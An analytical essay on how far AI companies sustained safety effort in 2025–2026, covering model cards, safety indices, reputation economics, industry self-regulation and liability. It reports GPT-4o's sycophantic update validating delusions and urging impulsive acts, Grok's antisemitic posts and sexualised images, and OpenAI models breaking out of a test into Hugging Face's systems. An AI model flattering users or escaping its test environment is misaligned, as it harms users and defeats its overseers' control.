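Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, to the public on 25 March 2025. It published a model card about three weeks later, on 16 April. The card was brief and contained little about tests for dangerous capabilities, and Google published a fuller version later that month. Google defended the delay by saying that the release was experimental and that it publishes cards when a model becomes generally available. But people were already using the model, and calling the release experimental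 did not change any risks it posed.

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, just after Grok's antisemitic posts had caused a public scandal, and published no system card with it. Safety researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI criticised the omission publicly. xAI published a card on 20 August, six weeks after the release. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) advised xAI to allow more testing before its future releases than it had allowed for Grok 4.

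Google and xAI may have finished their tests before release and written the model cards afterwards. But the delay meant that nobody outside the companies could check the results in the first weeks after release, when the models' faults were least known.

Some disclosure was new in 2025. Meta published its first safety framework in February, and xAI published a finished version of its own on the day it released the Grok 4 model card. Both companies had promised such frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and they kept that promise after the American government had lost interest in it. Later updates are harder to read as voluntary effort, because California passed its law on safety frameworks in September 2025.

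### Exceptions for what rivals do

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework and added the clause that lets it adjust its requirements when a rival is less careful. To use the clause, OpenAI must also judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The same revision removed persuasion, such as the use of AI for political manipulation, from the risks that the framework tracks. OpenAI said it would handle that risk through other policies.

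The clause changed what OpenAI may do in future, but not what it did in 2025, when it was adding safeguards to ChatGPT Agent. It makes OpenAI's restraint depend partly on its least careful competitor. If OpenAI lowered a requirement because of a rival, another company with a similar clause could then lower its own in response.

By June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic (in a 2026 policy revision), Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. One reviewer complained that none of the developers' frameworks requires strict application when competitors do not apply similar practices.

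### How well companies had kept their promises by the end of 2024

Individual cases can mislead because journalists and critics pick the most striking ones. Several groups have scored companies more systematically. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined 16 companies that had made eight safety commitments to the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous capabilities, protecting weights from theft and reporting publicly on risks. Trump's revocation of Biden's executive order did not cancel these commitments.

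The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, quoting the original wording for each. Two of them independently scored every company on every indicator and agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions (76%). The whole team settled the rest. A company got a point only if its own public documents showed it had met the indicator.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Meta scored 67%, and Apple, which signed last, scored 13%. xAI had not signed. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, had the six highest scores.

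Companies did especially badly on protecting model weights. The average for that commitment is 17% in the paper's abstract and 23% in its results. Palantir's score would account for the gap, since the text lists the company at 0% and the results table gives it 100%. Either way, most companies had published almost nothing about how they protected their models from theft.

A low score can mean that a company did little or that it published little. Some high scores are weaker evidence of effort than they seem. Companies that make no audio or image models got full marks for watermarking because the commitment did not apply to them. The researchers also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct contradicted them.

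The paper appeared in August 2025, but its evidence ends on 31 December 2024, three weeks before Trump took office. It is therefore a baseline from before the federal retreat. Nobody has repeated the scoring with later evidence, so the scores cannot show whether companies kept their promises less well in 2025. They also cannot show how much the promises changed what companies did, since companies might have done some of what they promised anyway.

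### Transparency in 2024 and 2025

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies out of 100 for what they disclosed about their main models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 41, close to the 2023 average of 37. Among the frontier companies, Anthropic lost 5 points, Google 6, OpenAI 14 and Meta 29, about half of its previous score. xAI, scored for the first time, got 14, tied with the image company Midjourney for the lowest score. IBM got 95, the highest score in the index's history.

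Much of the fall may come from changes in the index. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the other 36 were modified versions of old ones, often stricter. In earlier years, for example, a company could get a point for a vague description of its model's abilities, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have. The set of companies also changed, which affects the average score but not the changes in individual companies' scores.

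Participation is easier to compare than the scores. In 2024, Wan and colleagues asked 19 companies to submit a report on their own practices, and 14 did. In 2025 they asked 23, and only 7 did. Google, Meta and OpenAI submitted reports in both years, but Anthropic did so only in 2024. The researchers collected Anthropic's 2025 information themselves, which may explain some of its lost points, since companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher. The drop in participation is evidence that companies made less effort to be transparent, but it does little to explain why. One company that declined told the researchers that its team was too busy.

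A company can also become less transparent without doing less safety work. Only about a quarter of the indicators deal directly with risks, safeguards, incidents and oversight. Most of the others cover topics such as training data, energy use and customers. A company that stopped disclosing how much water it used to train a model would lose a point, though this would not make anyone less safe.

Still, the index contains some evidence about safety testing. Most of the companies published evaluations of their models' risks but often left out the details an outsider would need to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much the tests overlapped with its model's training data, and a model trained on the answers may appear safer or more capable than it is.

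Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* also finds that transparency declined in 2025 after improving in 2024. It adds that frontier model developers rarely report results on responsible AI benchmarks, even though the number of reported AI incidents is growing.

### Safety grades from 2024 to 2026

The Future of Life Institute has graded companies on safety four times. United Nations University's *AI Safety Alert* gives the results of the first edition, from December 2024: C for Anthropic, D+ for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, D− for xAI and F for Meta. In July 2025 the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* gave all five companies higher grades, although the threat of federal regulation had receded since the first edition. The panel finished scoring before xAI released Grok 4, so xAI's grade did not reflect the model's missing system card.

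For each edition, the institute collects public evidence, surveys the companies and passes everything to a panel of independent experts. In 2026, the panel's seven members gave each company a letter grade in six areas, using absolute standards but deciding for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute averages the grades into a score on the American scale, where 4.0 is an A and 2.0 is a C.

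The five frontier companies' average score was 1.76 in July 2025, 1.87 in December 2025 and 1.78 in July 2026. The average hardly moved, but between the last two editions xAI's score fell from 1.17 to 0.65 and Meta's rose from 1.10 to 1.32. The table shows the grades in each area for December 2025, with evidence up to 8 November, and for July 2026, with evidence up to 3 June.

| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
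|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | B → C+ | B → C+ | C+ → C+ | D → D+ | D → D− |
| Current harms | C+ → B− | C− → C | C → C | D+ → D− | F → F |
| Safety frameworks | C+ → B− | C+ → C+ | C+ → C | D+ → C− | D+ → D |
| Existential safety | D → D+ | D → D+ | D → D | F → F | F → F |
| Governance and accountability | B− → B | C+ → C | C− → C− | D → D+ | D → F |
| Information sharing | A− → B+ | B → B− | C → B− | D− → D+ | C → D |

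Anthropic's and OpenAI's grades fell most in risk assessment. The 2026 reviewers complained that no company had run controlled trials of how much its main model would help people cause serious harm, and that almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers finished their work only after many of its own employees had begun using the model. Most of these serious gaps also existed in 2025, so the grades may have fallen because reviewers had become less patient rather than because the companies had cut back.

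Meta's rise and xAI's fall have a similar weakness, because each partly reflects a change in the company's willingness to answer the institute's survey. Meta answered in 2026 after not answering in 2025, while xAI, for the first time, did not answer. Answering is itself one of the indicators, and it also gives reviewers more evidence to credit.

Comparisons over a longer period are even less reliable, because the panel changed between editions and the Future of Life Institute added indicators on safety incidents and military use in 2026. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies report, and that it is hard to distinguish a company with poor practices from one that discloses little. One indicator, whether a company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, measures agreement with a policy more than care in building models.

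SaferAI, a risk-management nonprofit, rates companies mainly on their published safety frameworks. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%, and judged all of them weak. Meta's and xAI's scores had risen since October 2024, when xAI scored 0, while Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's had fallen. SaferAI criticised Anthropic for dropping its commitment on insider threats just before releasing Claude Opus 4. SaferAI had made its method more detailed between the two ratings, so the scores are only roughly comparable.

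SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026. The Future of Life Institute also uses SaferAI's indicators to grade safety frameworks, although its own panel does the scoring. On those indicators, Google DeepMind had moved ahead of Meta by mid-2026, while Anthropic and OpenAI still ranked highest and xAI lowest.

### Spending, staff and other things outsiders cannot see

None of these measures shows how much a company spends on safety or how many people work on it. The 2026 survey included a question about how many full-time technical staff each company had in its safety research teams. Only Z.ai, a Chinese company, gave a number, "10+". OpenAI named the leaders of its safety teams and listed their projects, and Anthropic and Meta named teams. The reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team.

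Other researchers had the same difficulty. Wang and colleagues looked for documents showing that companies gave their trust and safety teams enough resources or authority, and found them only for Google and Inflection. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI each earned at most 3 of the 34 points in the part of the transparency index that covers training data, the cost of a model, the company's organisation chart and how it divides computing power between teams.

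Even a published headcount would need context. If a company's safety staff grew from 100 to 120 while its total staff grew from 1,000 to 1,500, the share working on safety would fall from 10% to 8%. That could count as more effort or less, depending on whether the safety work needed grows with the number of models, their capabilities or the number of people building them.

The few published spending figures are hard to interpret. OpenAI told the institute that the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit attached to the company, would invest at least $1 billion in the year from March 2026. One main purpose is to protect society against risks from AI, but the money also goes to other causes, and readers can't infer the budget of OpenAI's own safety teams from it.

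Security against theft is also hard to assess from outside, partly for good reason, since a detailed description of a company's defences would help an attacker. The public record probably understates restraint, because a company can abandon a dangerous line of research without disclosing it. The record may also omit cuts, such as unannounced reductions in internal testing time.

### Where effort held and where it fell

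The table lists the conduct and scores of the five frontier companies, except for product changes they made after lawsuits. The transparency column gives the change from 2024 to 2025 in the index by Wan and colleagues, and the last column gives the Future of Life Institute's scores for July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026.

| Company | Kept or added in 2025 | Cut, delayed or loosened in 2025 | Transparency | Safety scores |
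|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | ASL-3 safeguards; tests of OpenAI's models | Promise on theft by insiders; public definition of ASL-4; its own transparency report | −5 | 2.64, 2.67, 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Safeguards for ChatGPT Agent; tests of Anthropic's models; short delay of gpt-oss | Requirements if a rival is less careful; persuasion as a tracked risk | −14 | 2.10, 2.31, 2.28 |
| Google | Its own transparency report; answers to the Future of Life Institute's survey | Model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, three weeks late | −6 | 1.76, 2.08, 2.01 |
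| Meta | First safety framework; its own transparency report | Much of its disclosure about models | −29 | 1.06, 1.10, 1.32 |
| xAI | Finished safety framework | System card for Grok 4, six weeks late | New in 2025, with 14 points | 1.23, 1.17, 0.65 |

Safety effort varied more clearly by type than by year. Safeguards held up best, at least at Anthropic and OpenAI, which added protections as their models became more dangerous. Disclosure did worst, although Meta and xAI published their first safety frameworks. Companies attached more conditions to their promises of restraint, and they actually held back too rarely to show a trend.

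No company cut everything. Meta lost more transparency points than any other frontier company but improved its safety framework, and Anthropic weakened a promise in the same month that it strengthened its protections. In every edition of the institute's index from July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ranked above Google, and all three ranked well above Meta and xAI. The threat of federal regulation faded for all five at once, so that change alone cannot explain why they differed so much, or why Anthropic and OpenAI added costly safeguards that year while xAI released its best model without a system card.

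## Reputation with the public

A company's reputational risk is the future business and goodwill it could lose if outsiders learn of a lapse. Companies with famous consumer products have the most to lose, yet in 2025 Anthropic, which had far fewer consumer users, got better safety grades than Google, Meta and OpenAI. Reputation with the public alone can't explain that ranking, though it may explain particular decisions.

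Concern for public reputation overlaps with two other motives, fear of regulation and the need to satisfy business customers. Scandals can lead to regulation, so a company that fears bad headlines may actually fear the law that could follow. When a scandal breaks and no government seems likely to act, only the fear of losing users gives the company a reason to respond. Business customers also care about a supplier's reputation, but they can audit the supplier, whereas someone who uses a chatbot at home has to rely on the company's promises and on what other people report.

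### When a promise that nobody can enforce is worth keeping

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked why a seller would keep a promise to customers who cannot judge quality before they buy. They assumed that no court enforces the promise and that managers care only about money. A seller that cheats saves the cost of good quality for one period. Every customer then hears about it and stops buying that seller's products unless they can check the quality in advance.

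Even this punishment fails under perfect competition. The price of a good product then only just covers its cost, so a seller that loses its future customers gives up no profit, and it will cheat. Customers foresee this and refuse to pay for more than the lowest quality. The promise becomes credible only when the price is high enough that an honest seller keeps earning more profit than it could in another business.

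Let π be an honest seller's profit in each period, G its profit in the one period when it cheats, and r the interest rate per period. Honesty pays if

G/π < (1 + r)/r

At an interest rate of 5%, cheating is worthwhile only if it brings in more than 21 times a normal period's profit. A company that expects to run out of money or fall hopelessly behind cares much less about the distant future. If it discounts future profits at 50%, the threshold falls to 3 times a normal period's profit. A race between AI companies can therefore weaken the reputational motive even if customers remain just as ready to punish a lapse.

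Klein and Leffler assume that every customer finds out. Their condition can be simplified and extended to lapses that may stay hidden. Let p be the probability that outsiders learn of a lapse, L the value of the future business that the company would then lose, and S the amount it saves by cutting the corner. A company that cares only about money keeps its promise if

p × L ≥ S

Suppose a company could save $200 million by skipping a set of safety tests but would lose $5 billion in future business if the public found out. It will run the tests if the chance of discovery is at least 4%. If only a tenth of that business would leave, the loss falls to $500 million and the chance of discovery has to be at least 40%.

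A company's past spending also affects how much it can lose. Klein and Leffler argue that investments which lose their value if customers leave, such as brand advertising, help to guarantee quality. For the same money, the goodwill attached to a name like ChatGPT is a stronger guarantee than a data centre, because after a scandal the company could lease the data centre to a competitor but not the goodwill.

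### Which lapses the public can see

The public quickly notices some faults in AI products. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week in the spring of 2025, so a change in how it talked to them became news within days. Klein and Leffler point out that when information spreads imperfectly among customers, cheating them is less rewarding for a larger company, because a customer's friends and relatives are more likely to have bought from it too.

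Users can't see whether a company has tested whether its model can help someone make biological weapons. Most never ask about pathogens, and anyone who deliberately gets dangerous help is unlikely to complain. Specialists noticed that Grok 4 had no system card, but the omission meant little to most people who used it.

The public also learns little about catastrophic risk from experience. If a careless company has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, it has about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one. Its record would then look the same as a careful company's. In Klein and Leffler's model, customers discover poor quality after one purchase, but the public might discover that an AI company was careless only once it was too late to switch.

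The reputational motive is strongest for faults that are frequent, easy to understand and embarrassing in a screenshot. Outside researchers and journalists can extend it to other faults by publishing test results or leaked documents, which makes the public more likely to learn of them. They can't do much to increase the developer's losses if readers don't care and keep using the product.

### When one company's accident hurts the others

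For reputation to motivate safety, the public also has to blame the right company. Klein and Leffler note that if buyers can't tell sellers apart, one seller's poor quality reduces the whole industry's future sales, so each seller has less reason to keep its own quality high.

Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, measured this shared reputation in the American chemical industry. They studied 92 accidents at chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000, leaving out the 1984 Bhopal disaster because it was so extreme. For each accident, they compared the share prices of other companies with chemical operations five days later with the prices they would have expected without the accident. Their sample covered 735 companies.

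Before Bhopal, an accident at a chemical company cost other companies in the same branch of the industry about 0.3% of their share value on average. Between Bhopal and the start of the industry's Responsible Care programme, the average loss was about 1.1%, and after the programme began it was negligible. The company that had the accident lost about 1% on average over the whole period, which is similar to what its rivals lost between Bhopal and the start of the programme.

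As with the share-price falls of 1989, investors may have feared stricter rules as much as lost customers. Barnett and King's models also explain only 1% to 2% of the variation in share prices, which is unsurprising because so much other news affects prices.

A shared reputation encourages free-riding. Suppose an accident involving an escaped AI model would cost five equally large companies $10 billion in lost business, or $2 billion each. One of them could spend $500 million to make such an accident 10 percentage points less likely. That would save the industry $1 billion on average, but the company itself only $200 million, so it would not make the investment. The other four would save $800 million between them if it did, so they would be better off if they could make it spend the money.

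Whether an AI failure damages one company's reputation or the whole industry's depends on the kind of failure. When a chatbot insults people, its name appears in the headlines, and a competitor may pick up the users who leave. If an AI agent broke out of a test and attacked a hospital, people might become afraid of agents in general. Shared reputation therefore matters more for the accidents that most resemble catastrophic risk, where companies are also most tempted to free-ride on each other's safety efforts.

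### What Responsible Care achieved

After Bhopal, American chemical companies tried together to repair their reputation. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. The industry's own polls showed that most people did not distinguish between companies unless they lived within a few miles of a plant. In 1989 the main trade association made Responsible Care a condition of membership. The programme listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets for pollution, and for years no outsider checked whether members followed it.

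*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether members of the Responsible Care programme improved faster than other companies. King and Lenox used government records of toxic releases from 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 facilities that belonged to about 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's releases with those expected for its size and line of business.

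King and Lenox found no sign that members of the programme improved faster than non-members. In their main models, members improved more slowly. When they controlled for fixed differences between companies, the effect was no longer statistically significant. This test also gave no evidence that the programme helped, though it has little power because it relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period.

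Large, well-known companies were more likely to join, as one would expect if they had the most reputation to protect. So were companies that polluted more than others in their line of business. King and Lenox suggest that membership gave poor performers a "smoke screen" that made it harder for outsiders to tell them from cleaner companies. But they could not rule out that members looked dirtier because they reported their releases more carefully.

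Together, the two studies suggest that the programme protected the industry's reputation without making its plants cleaner. Barnett and King found that the benefit arose because accidents at member companies did less damage to the rest of the industry once the programme existed. They think plant tours, advertising and quick, coordinated communication after accidents reassured people. Companies that never joined gained as much protection as members.

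In a later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) examined 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership in the programme raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants. But in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that the programme prevented about 3 accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. With another statistical method, the estimate was only 0.66 per 100 plants.

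One possible reason for the difference is that an explosion makes the news and a gradual increase in emissions usually doesn't, even though the government publishes the figures. If so, Responsible Care improved the kind of safety that the public noticed. An AI industry programme driven by the same motive might reduce embarrassing incidents but not the risks that only specialists follow.

Outside checks may not be enough to make self-regulation effective. Responsible Care made third-party certification mandatory in 2005, but Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found that it had no statistically significant effect on accidents. King later argued in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, published by the Tuck School of Business, that effective programmes also need pressure from campaign groups or the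 threat of regulation to discipline their members.

### How nuclear companies policed one another

Concern for a shared reputation motivated safety effort in the American nuclear power industry. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, its companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. Barnett and King quote INPO's founding chairman as saying that each licence holder was "a hostage of each other licensee".

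The national commission that investigated the 2010 BP Deepwater Horizon oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico studied the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) as a possible model for oil companies. INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years with a team of about 20 people. Many of them worked for other nuclear companies and knew what to look for. INPO graded each site from 1, the best, to 5, which meant the site had to shut down.

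Once a year, INPO's president privately gathered the chief executives of all 26 companies and told them every site's grade. An executive whose site had received a 4 had to explain why at the meeting. The industry's mutual insurer also saw the grades and charged companies less for plants with better ones. A company that left INPO risked losing its insurance.

INPO showed its power at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. From 1984 its inspectors reported serious problems there, including workers asleep on the job, and the owner did too little about them. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission eventually ordered the plant shut. When the owner proposed a recovery plan, a panel convened by INPO criticized it so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, INPO also persuaded other companies to shut plants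 or delay opening them until they had fixed specific faults.

However, INPO's success is weak evidence that the public has power as customers. Most households could not choose which power station supplied them, so they could hardly punish a careless company by switching to another. The industry was more afraid of voters and regulators, and INPO could report a stubborn company to the federal regulator, which had the power to close it down.

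The National Commission concluded that self-policing can supplement government oversight but not replace it. It cited coal ash, the toxic waste from coal-fired power stations, as one warning. Electricity companies fended off regulation with a voluntary plan for handling the ash, and in 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of it.

AI companies share some of the conditions that made INPO possible, since there are few of them and their engineers understand one another's work. Anthropic and OpenAI came closest to a peer inspection when they tested each other's models in 2025, but neither could raise the other's insurance premium, as a poor INPO rating can. Under the Joint Commitment, auditors will report to each company's own board but not to competitors' chief executives, who would also see the results under INPO's system.

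### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

OpenAI's withdrawal of a faulty update in April 2025 is the clearest case of public reputation influencing an AI company's conduct. The update, released on 25 April, made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that, as well as flattering people, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

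After OpenAI released a ChatGPT update on 25 April 2025, users quickly posted examples of its sycophancy. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model supported delusions and destructive ideas, and growing concern among AI experts and former executives. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised changes to training and stronger protections for honesty. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, called the explanation "relatively thin". He had already heard from several journalists who wanted to cover the problem. On 2 May OpenAI published a much longer account, in which it also promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release. Willison praised this account for its detail about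 how the company tests its updates.

The pressure on OpenAI in those three days probably came from users, the press and its own staff. No regulator forced the company to act, and investors showed no public sign of alarm. Advertisers had no influence because ChatGPT did not carry advertisements at the time.

OpenAI gave up little in the withdrawal because it could switch back to the previous version. The withdrawal was therefore weak evidence of how much the company would sacrifice for safety. Keeping the promise to block releases could require giving up more, and OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 is at least consistent with that promise.

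In OpenAI's small trials before the release, people liked the new version. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. Users' immediate reactions had encouraged the fault, and OpenAI corrected it only after public ridicule.

### Grok's two scandals

Grok, xAI's chatbot, answers people publicly on the social network X, so its failures are unusually visible. By Klein and Leffler's reasoning, xAI should have been especially careful. In May 2025, after Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, xAI promised tighter checks on changes to Grok's instructions and a 24-hour monitoring team.

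On 8 July 2025 Grok praised Hitler and made antisemitic remarks in a series of posts. xAI had recently added an instruction for it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. As users spread screenshots, xAI deleted posts, temporarily stopped Grok from replying in text and removed the instruction. A Turkish court ordered some of Grok's content blocked the next day, and Poland said it would complain to the European Commission. xAI apologised on 12 July. It had begun to act before those governments did, so the first correction looks like a response to public outrage.

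The commercial punishment was slight. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, the day after the posts. On 14 July the Pentagon announced contracts with four AI companies, including one with xAI worth up to $200 million. Advertisers did not boycott X as they had in November 2023, when Apple, Disney and IBM stopped advertising there after Musk endorsed an antisemitic post.

The second scandal began in late December 2025, when people used Grok to turn photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images. Many of the victims had never used Grok and had no custom to withdraw. This time governments moved before xAI made its main changes:

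- On 2 January 2026 India gave X 72 hours to deal with the images.
- On 9 January X limited image generation in Grok's public replies to paying subscribers, which left paying users able to make them.
- Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the following two days, and on 12 January Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation.
- On 14 January California's attorney general announced an investigation. X said the same day that it would stop everyone, including subscribers, from using Grok on the network to edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing.

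xAI first kept the feature for its paying customers, and restricted it more broadly only after two countries had blocked the product. Regulatory threat explains the broader restriction better than fear of losing users does. The two motives can't be completely separated, though, because public anger came first and helped to bring the governments in.

Investors gave xAI little reason to change. On 6 January, in the middle of the scandal, the company announced that it had raised $20 billion, more than the $15 billion it had sought. The investors may have expected the scandal to pass, or cared more about xAI's models and computing power than about its reputation. Either way, the scandal cost xAI little compared with what it hoped to earn.

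In all three cases the company fixed the fault people were talking about. OpenAI also promised broader changes to how it approves releases. A lasting effect on the rest of xAI's safety work is hard to find, and the company's overall safety grade fell in 2026. Ownership may explain part of the difference, since Musk controls both xAI and X and can tolerate losses that would worry a chief executive with less control.

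### Whether users choose a model for its safety

Public outrage sustains safety effort only if it affects which products people use. ChatGPT's audience grew from about 500 million weekly users at the time of the sycophancy scandal to about 800 million in October 2025. It might have grown faster without the scandal, but users did not leave in large numbers.

Customers can push a company away from a change that it presents as safer, because some of them prefer the less cautious product. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, it advertised the new model as less sycophantic. Many people complained that they missed the old model's warmth, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Many of these users valued a familiar companion, and they were not asking for the April version that OpenAI had withdrawn.

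People sometimes reward a company for its principles. Anthropic's Claude reached the top of Apple's US chart of free apps in early 2026, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. That dispute was easy to understand and had been front-page news for days, so it is weak evidence of whether users would switch to a company because it tests more thoroughly for biological risks.

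Labels could make such differences easier to see. Lyon and Maxwell noted in Resources that a campaign group's approval, often given as a formal certificate, can increase sales of environmentally friendly products. The letter grades that the Future of Life Institute gives AI companies are a step toward such labels, though users don't see them when choosing an app. Lyon and Maxwell also warned that a certificate can give companies a reason to lobby against stricter government standards.

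A reputation for restraint can also lose a company customers. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its October 2026 prospectus that the Pentagon dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts decide. Customers might delay purchases or go elsewhere. The same refusal that attracted members of the public could make other buyers nervous, and a company that cared only about its reputation would have to decide which group was worth more.

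## Lawsuits, liability and insurance

People who have never used a chatbot can't punish its developer by switching to a rival, but they can sue if it harms them. Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one causes, protects some victims whom the reputational motive does not. It also depends less on who holds power in Washington. While the threat of federal regulation faded in 2025, families were suing AI companies under decades-old laws.

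Within weeks of the best-known suit, OpenAI changed how ChatGPT treats teenagers. Against catastrophe, however, liability gives companies a much weaker incentive.

### How liability differs from regulation

Regulators set rules before anyone is hurt, and they can punish a company for breaking them even if no harm follows. Liability begins with an injured person, who has to persuade a court that the company caused the injury. In the United States, liability comes mostly from tort law, which state judges have built up case by case, so it needs no new statute. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that everyone, including AI developers, already owes a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property.

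A court can hold a developer liable on several grounds:

- **Negligence** means failing to take reasonable care. The victim has to show what the developer should have done differently, such as running a test or adding a safeguard.
- **Product liability** applies to defective products. The rules vary between states. Some resemble negligence, while others make the seller pay however careful it was. In 2024 most courts still did not treat software as a product unless it was part of a physical one.
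- **Strict liability** makes a company pay for harm it caused even if it took every reasonable precaution. Courts apply it to a few unusually dangerous activities, such as keeping wild animals or storing explosives in a city.

In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues thought an AI company could be liable for careless development if researchers testing its model prompted it to write a computer worm that escaped and damaged machines around the world. Two years later, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems. More than a dozen state attorneys general then asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the incident, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*.

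Courts have some advantages over regulators. They can judge each case by the technology of the day, and a company would find it harder to win over the courts of 50 states than to win over a single agency. But a claim can take years to reach judgment, and most claims end in a settlement that doesn't clarify the law.

### How much of the harm a company feels

In the standard economic model of liability, a company chooses how much to spend on care, x, so as to minimise

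x + q × p(x) × min(H, A)

Here p(x) is the chance of an accident, which falls as the company spends more, and H is the harm an accident would do. A is the most the company can pay, so its bill is the smaller of H and A. The chance that a court holds the company liable for an accident is q, which is below 1 because victims may not know what hurt them or may be unable to prove it.

Suppose a catastrophe would do $1 trillion of harm, the company could pay $100 billion, and the chance q that it would have to pay is 0.3. The company expects to pay $30 billion if the catastrophe happens, which is 3% of the harm. A testing programme that cost $50 million and made the catastrophe 0.1 percentage points less likely would save society $1 billion on average. It would save the company only $30 million, so a company that cared only about liability would not run it.

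How far a company underspends on safety depends on how quickly spending reduces the risk. As a simple case, let the chance of an accident be inversely proportional to safety spending x, so that p(x) = k/x for some constant k. If the company bears harm D, it minimises x + kD/x by spending x = √(kD). A company that bears only 3% of the harm then spends √0.03, or about 17%, of what would be best for society.

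The result is very different for everyday harms. If a chatbot does $10 million of harm to a user, a large company can pay all of it, and the saved conversation shows what the chatbot wrote. If q is 0.8, the company bears 80% of the harm. Liability should therefore lead to strong safeguards when victims can tell that they were harmed and what caused it, but weak safeguards against catastrophe.

The law's limits sharpen the contrast. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges sometimes restrict damages for very large harms because "enormous" liability seems unfair. Election interference may cause no injury that a court can value in money. If a catastrophe killed most potential plaintiffs, q would be close to zero.

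### Whether the largest companies could pay

Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it cannot pay for all the harm it causes. Liability cannot fully deter such a company. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, Trout (2025) asked whether AI developers could pay $20 billion, roughly the most commercial insurance any company can buy. Trout works for an AI insurer and so has a stake in the subject.

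Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could clearly pay for a loss of that size, since each has net assets and annual revenue in the hundreds of billions. Smaller start-ups plausibly could not. Anthropic and OpenAI might have had to raise the money from investors, who could have refused. xAI looked more able to pay because it had a valuable supercomputer and Elon Musk's fortune behind it. These assessments rest on figures from the first half of 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI have grown a great deal since then, so none of the five frontier companies is likely to be judgment-proof for such a loss.

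This is compatible with the 3% in the example above, where the loss was $1 trillion. If a company that has $100 billion causes $20 billion of harm, one-fiftieth as much, it bears 30% of the loss in the model, and only the difficulty of winning a case against it weakens its incentive. The same holds for much larger disasters if the company is worth trillions, although a disaster would also reduce its value. So except in the most extreme cases, what victims can prove probably matters more than how rich the company is.

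Trout doubts that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would run their companies very differently if the law made them hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accident victims, because the race for market share matters more to them. A start-up that falls behind can lose its investors, while a rare accident may never happen. This is an intuition, not a measurement, but it gives reason to doubt that any change in liability would do much to slow a company that believes it is in a race.

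### The lawsuits over chatbots

The first important case was against Character.AI, which is not a frontier AI developer. Its product lets people talk to invented characters, and many of its users were teenagers. In October 2024 Megan Garcia, of Florida, sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). She also sued its founders and Google, which had rehired them.

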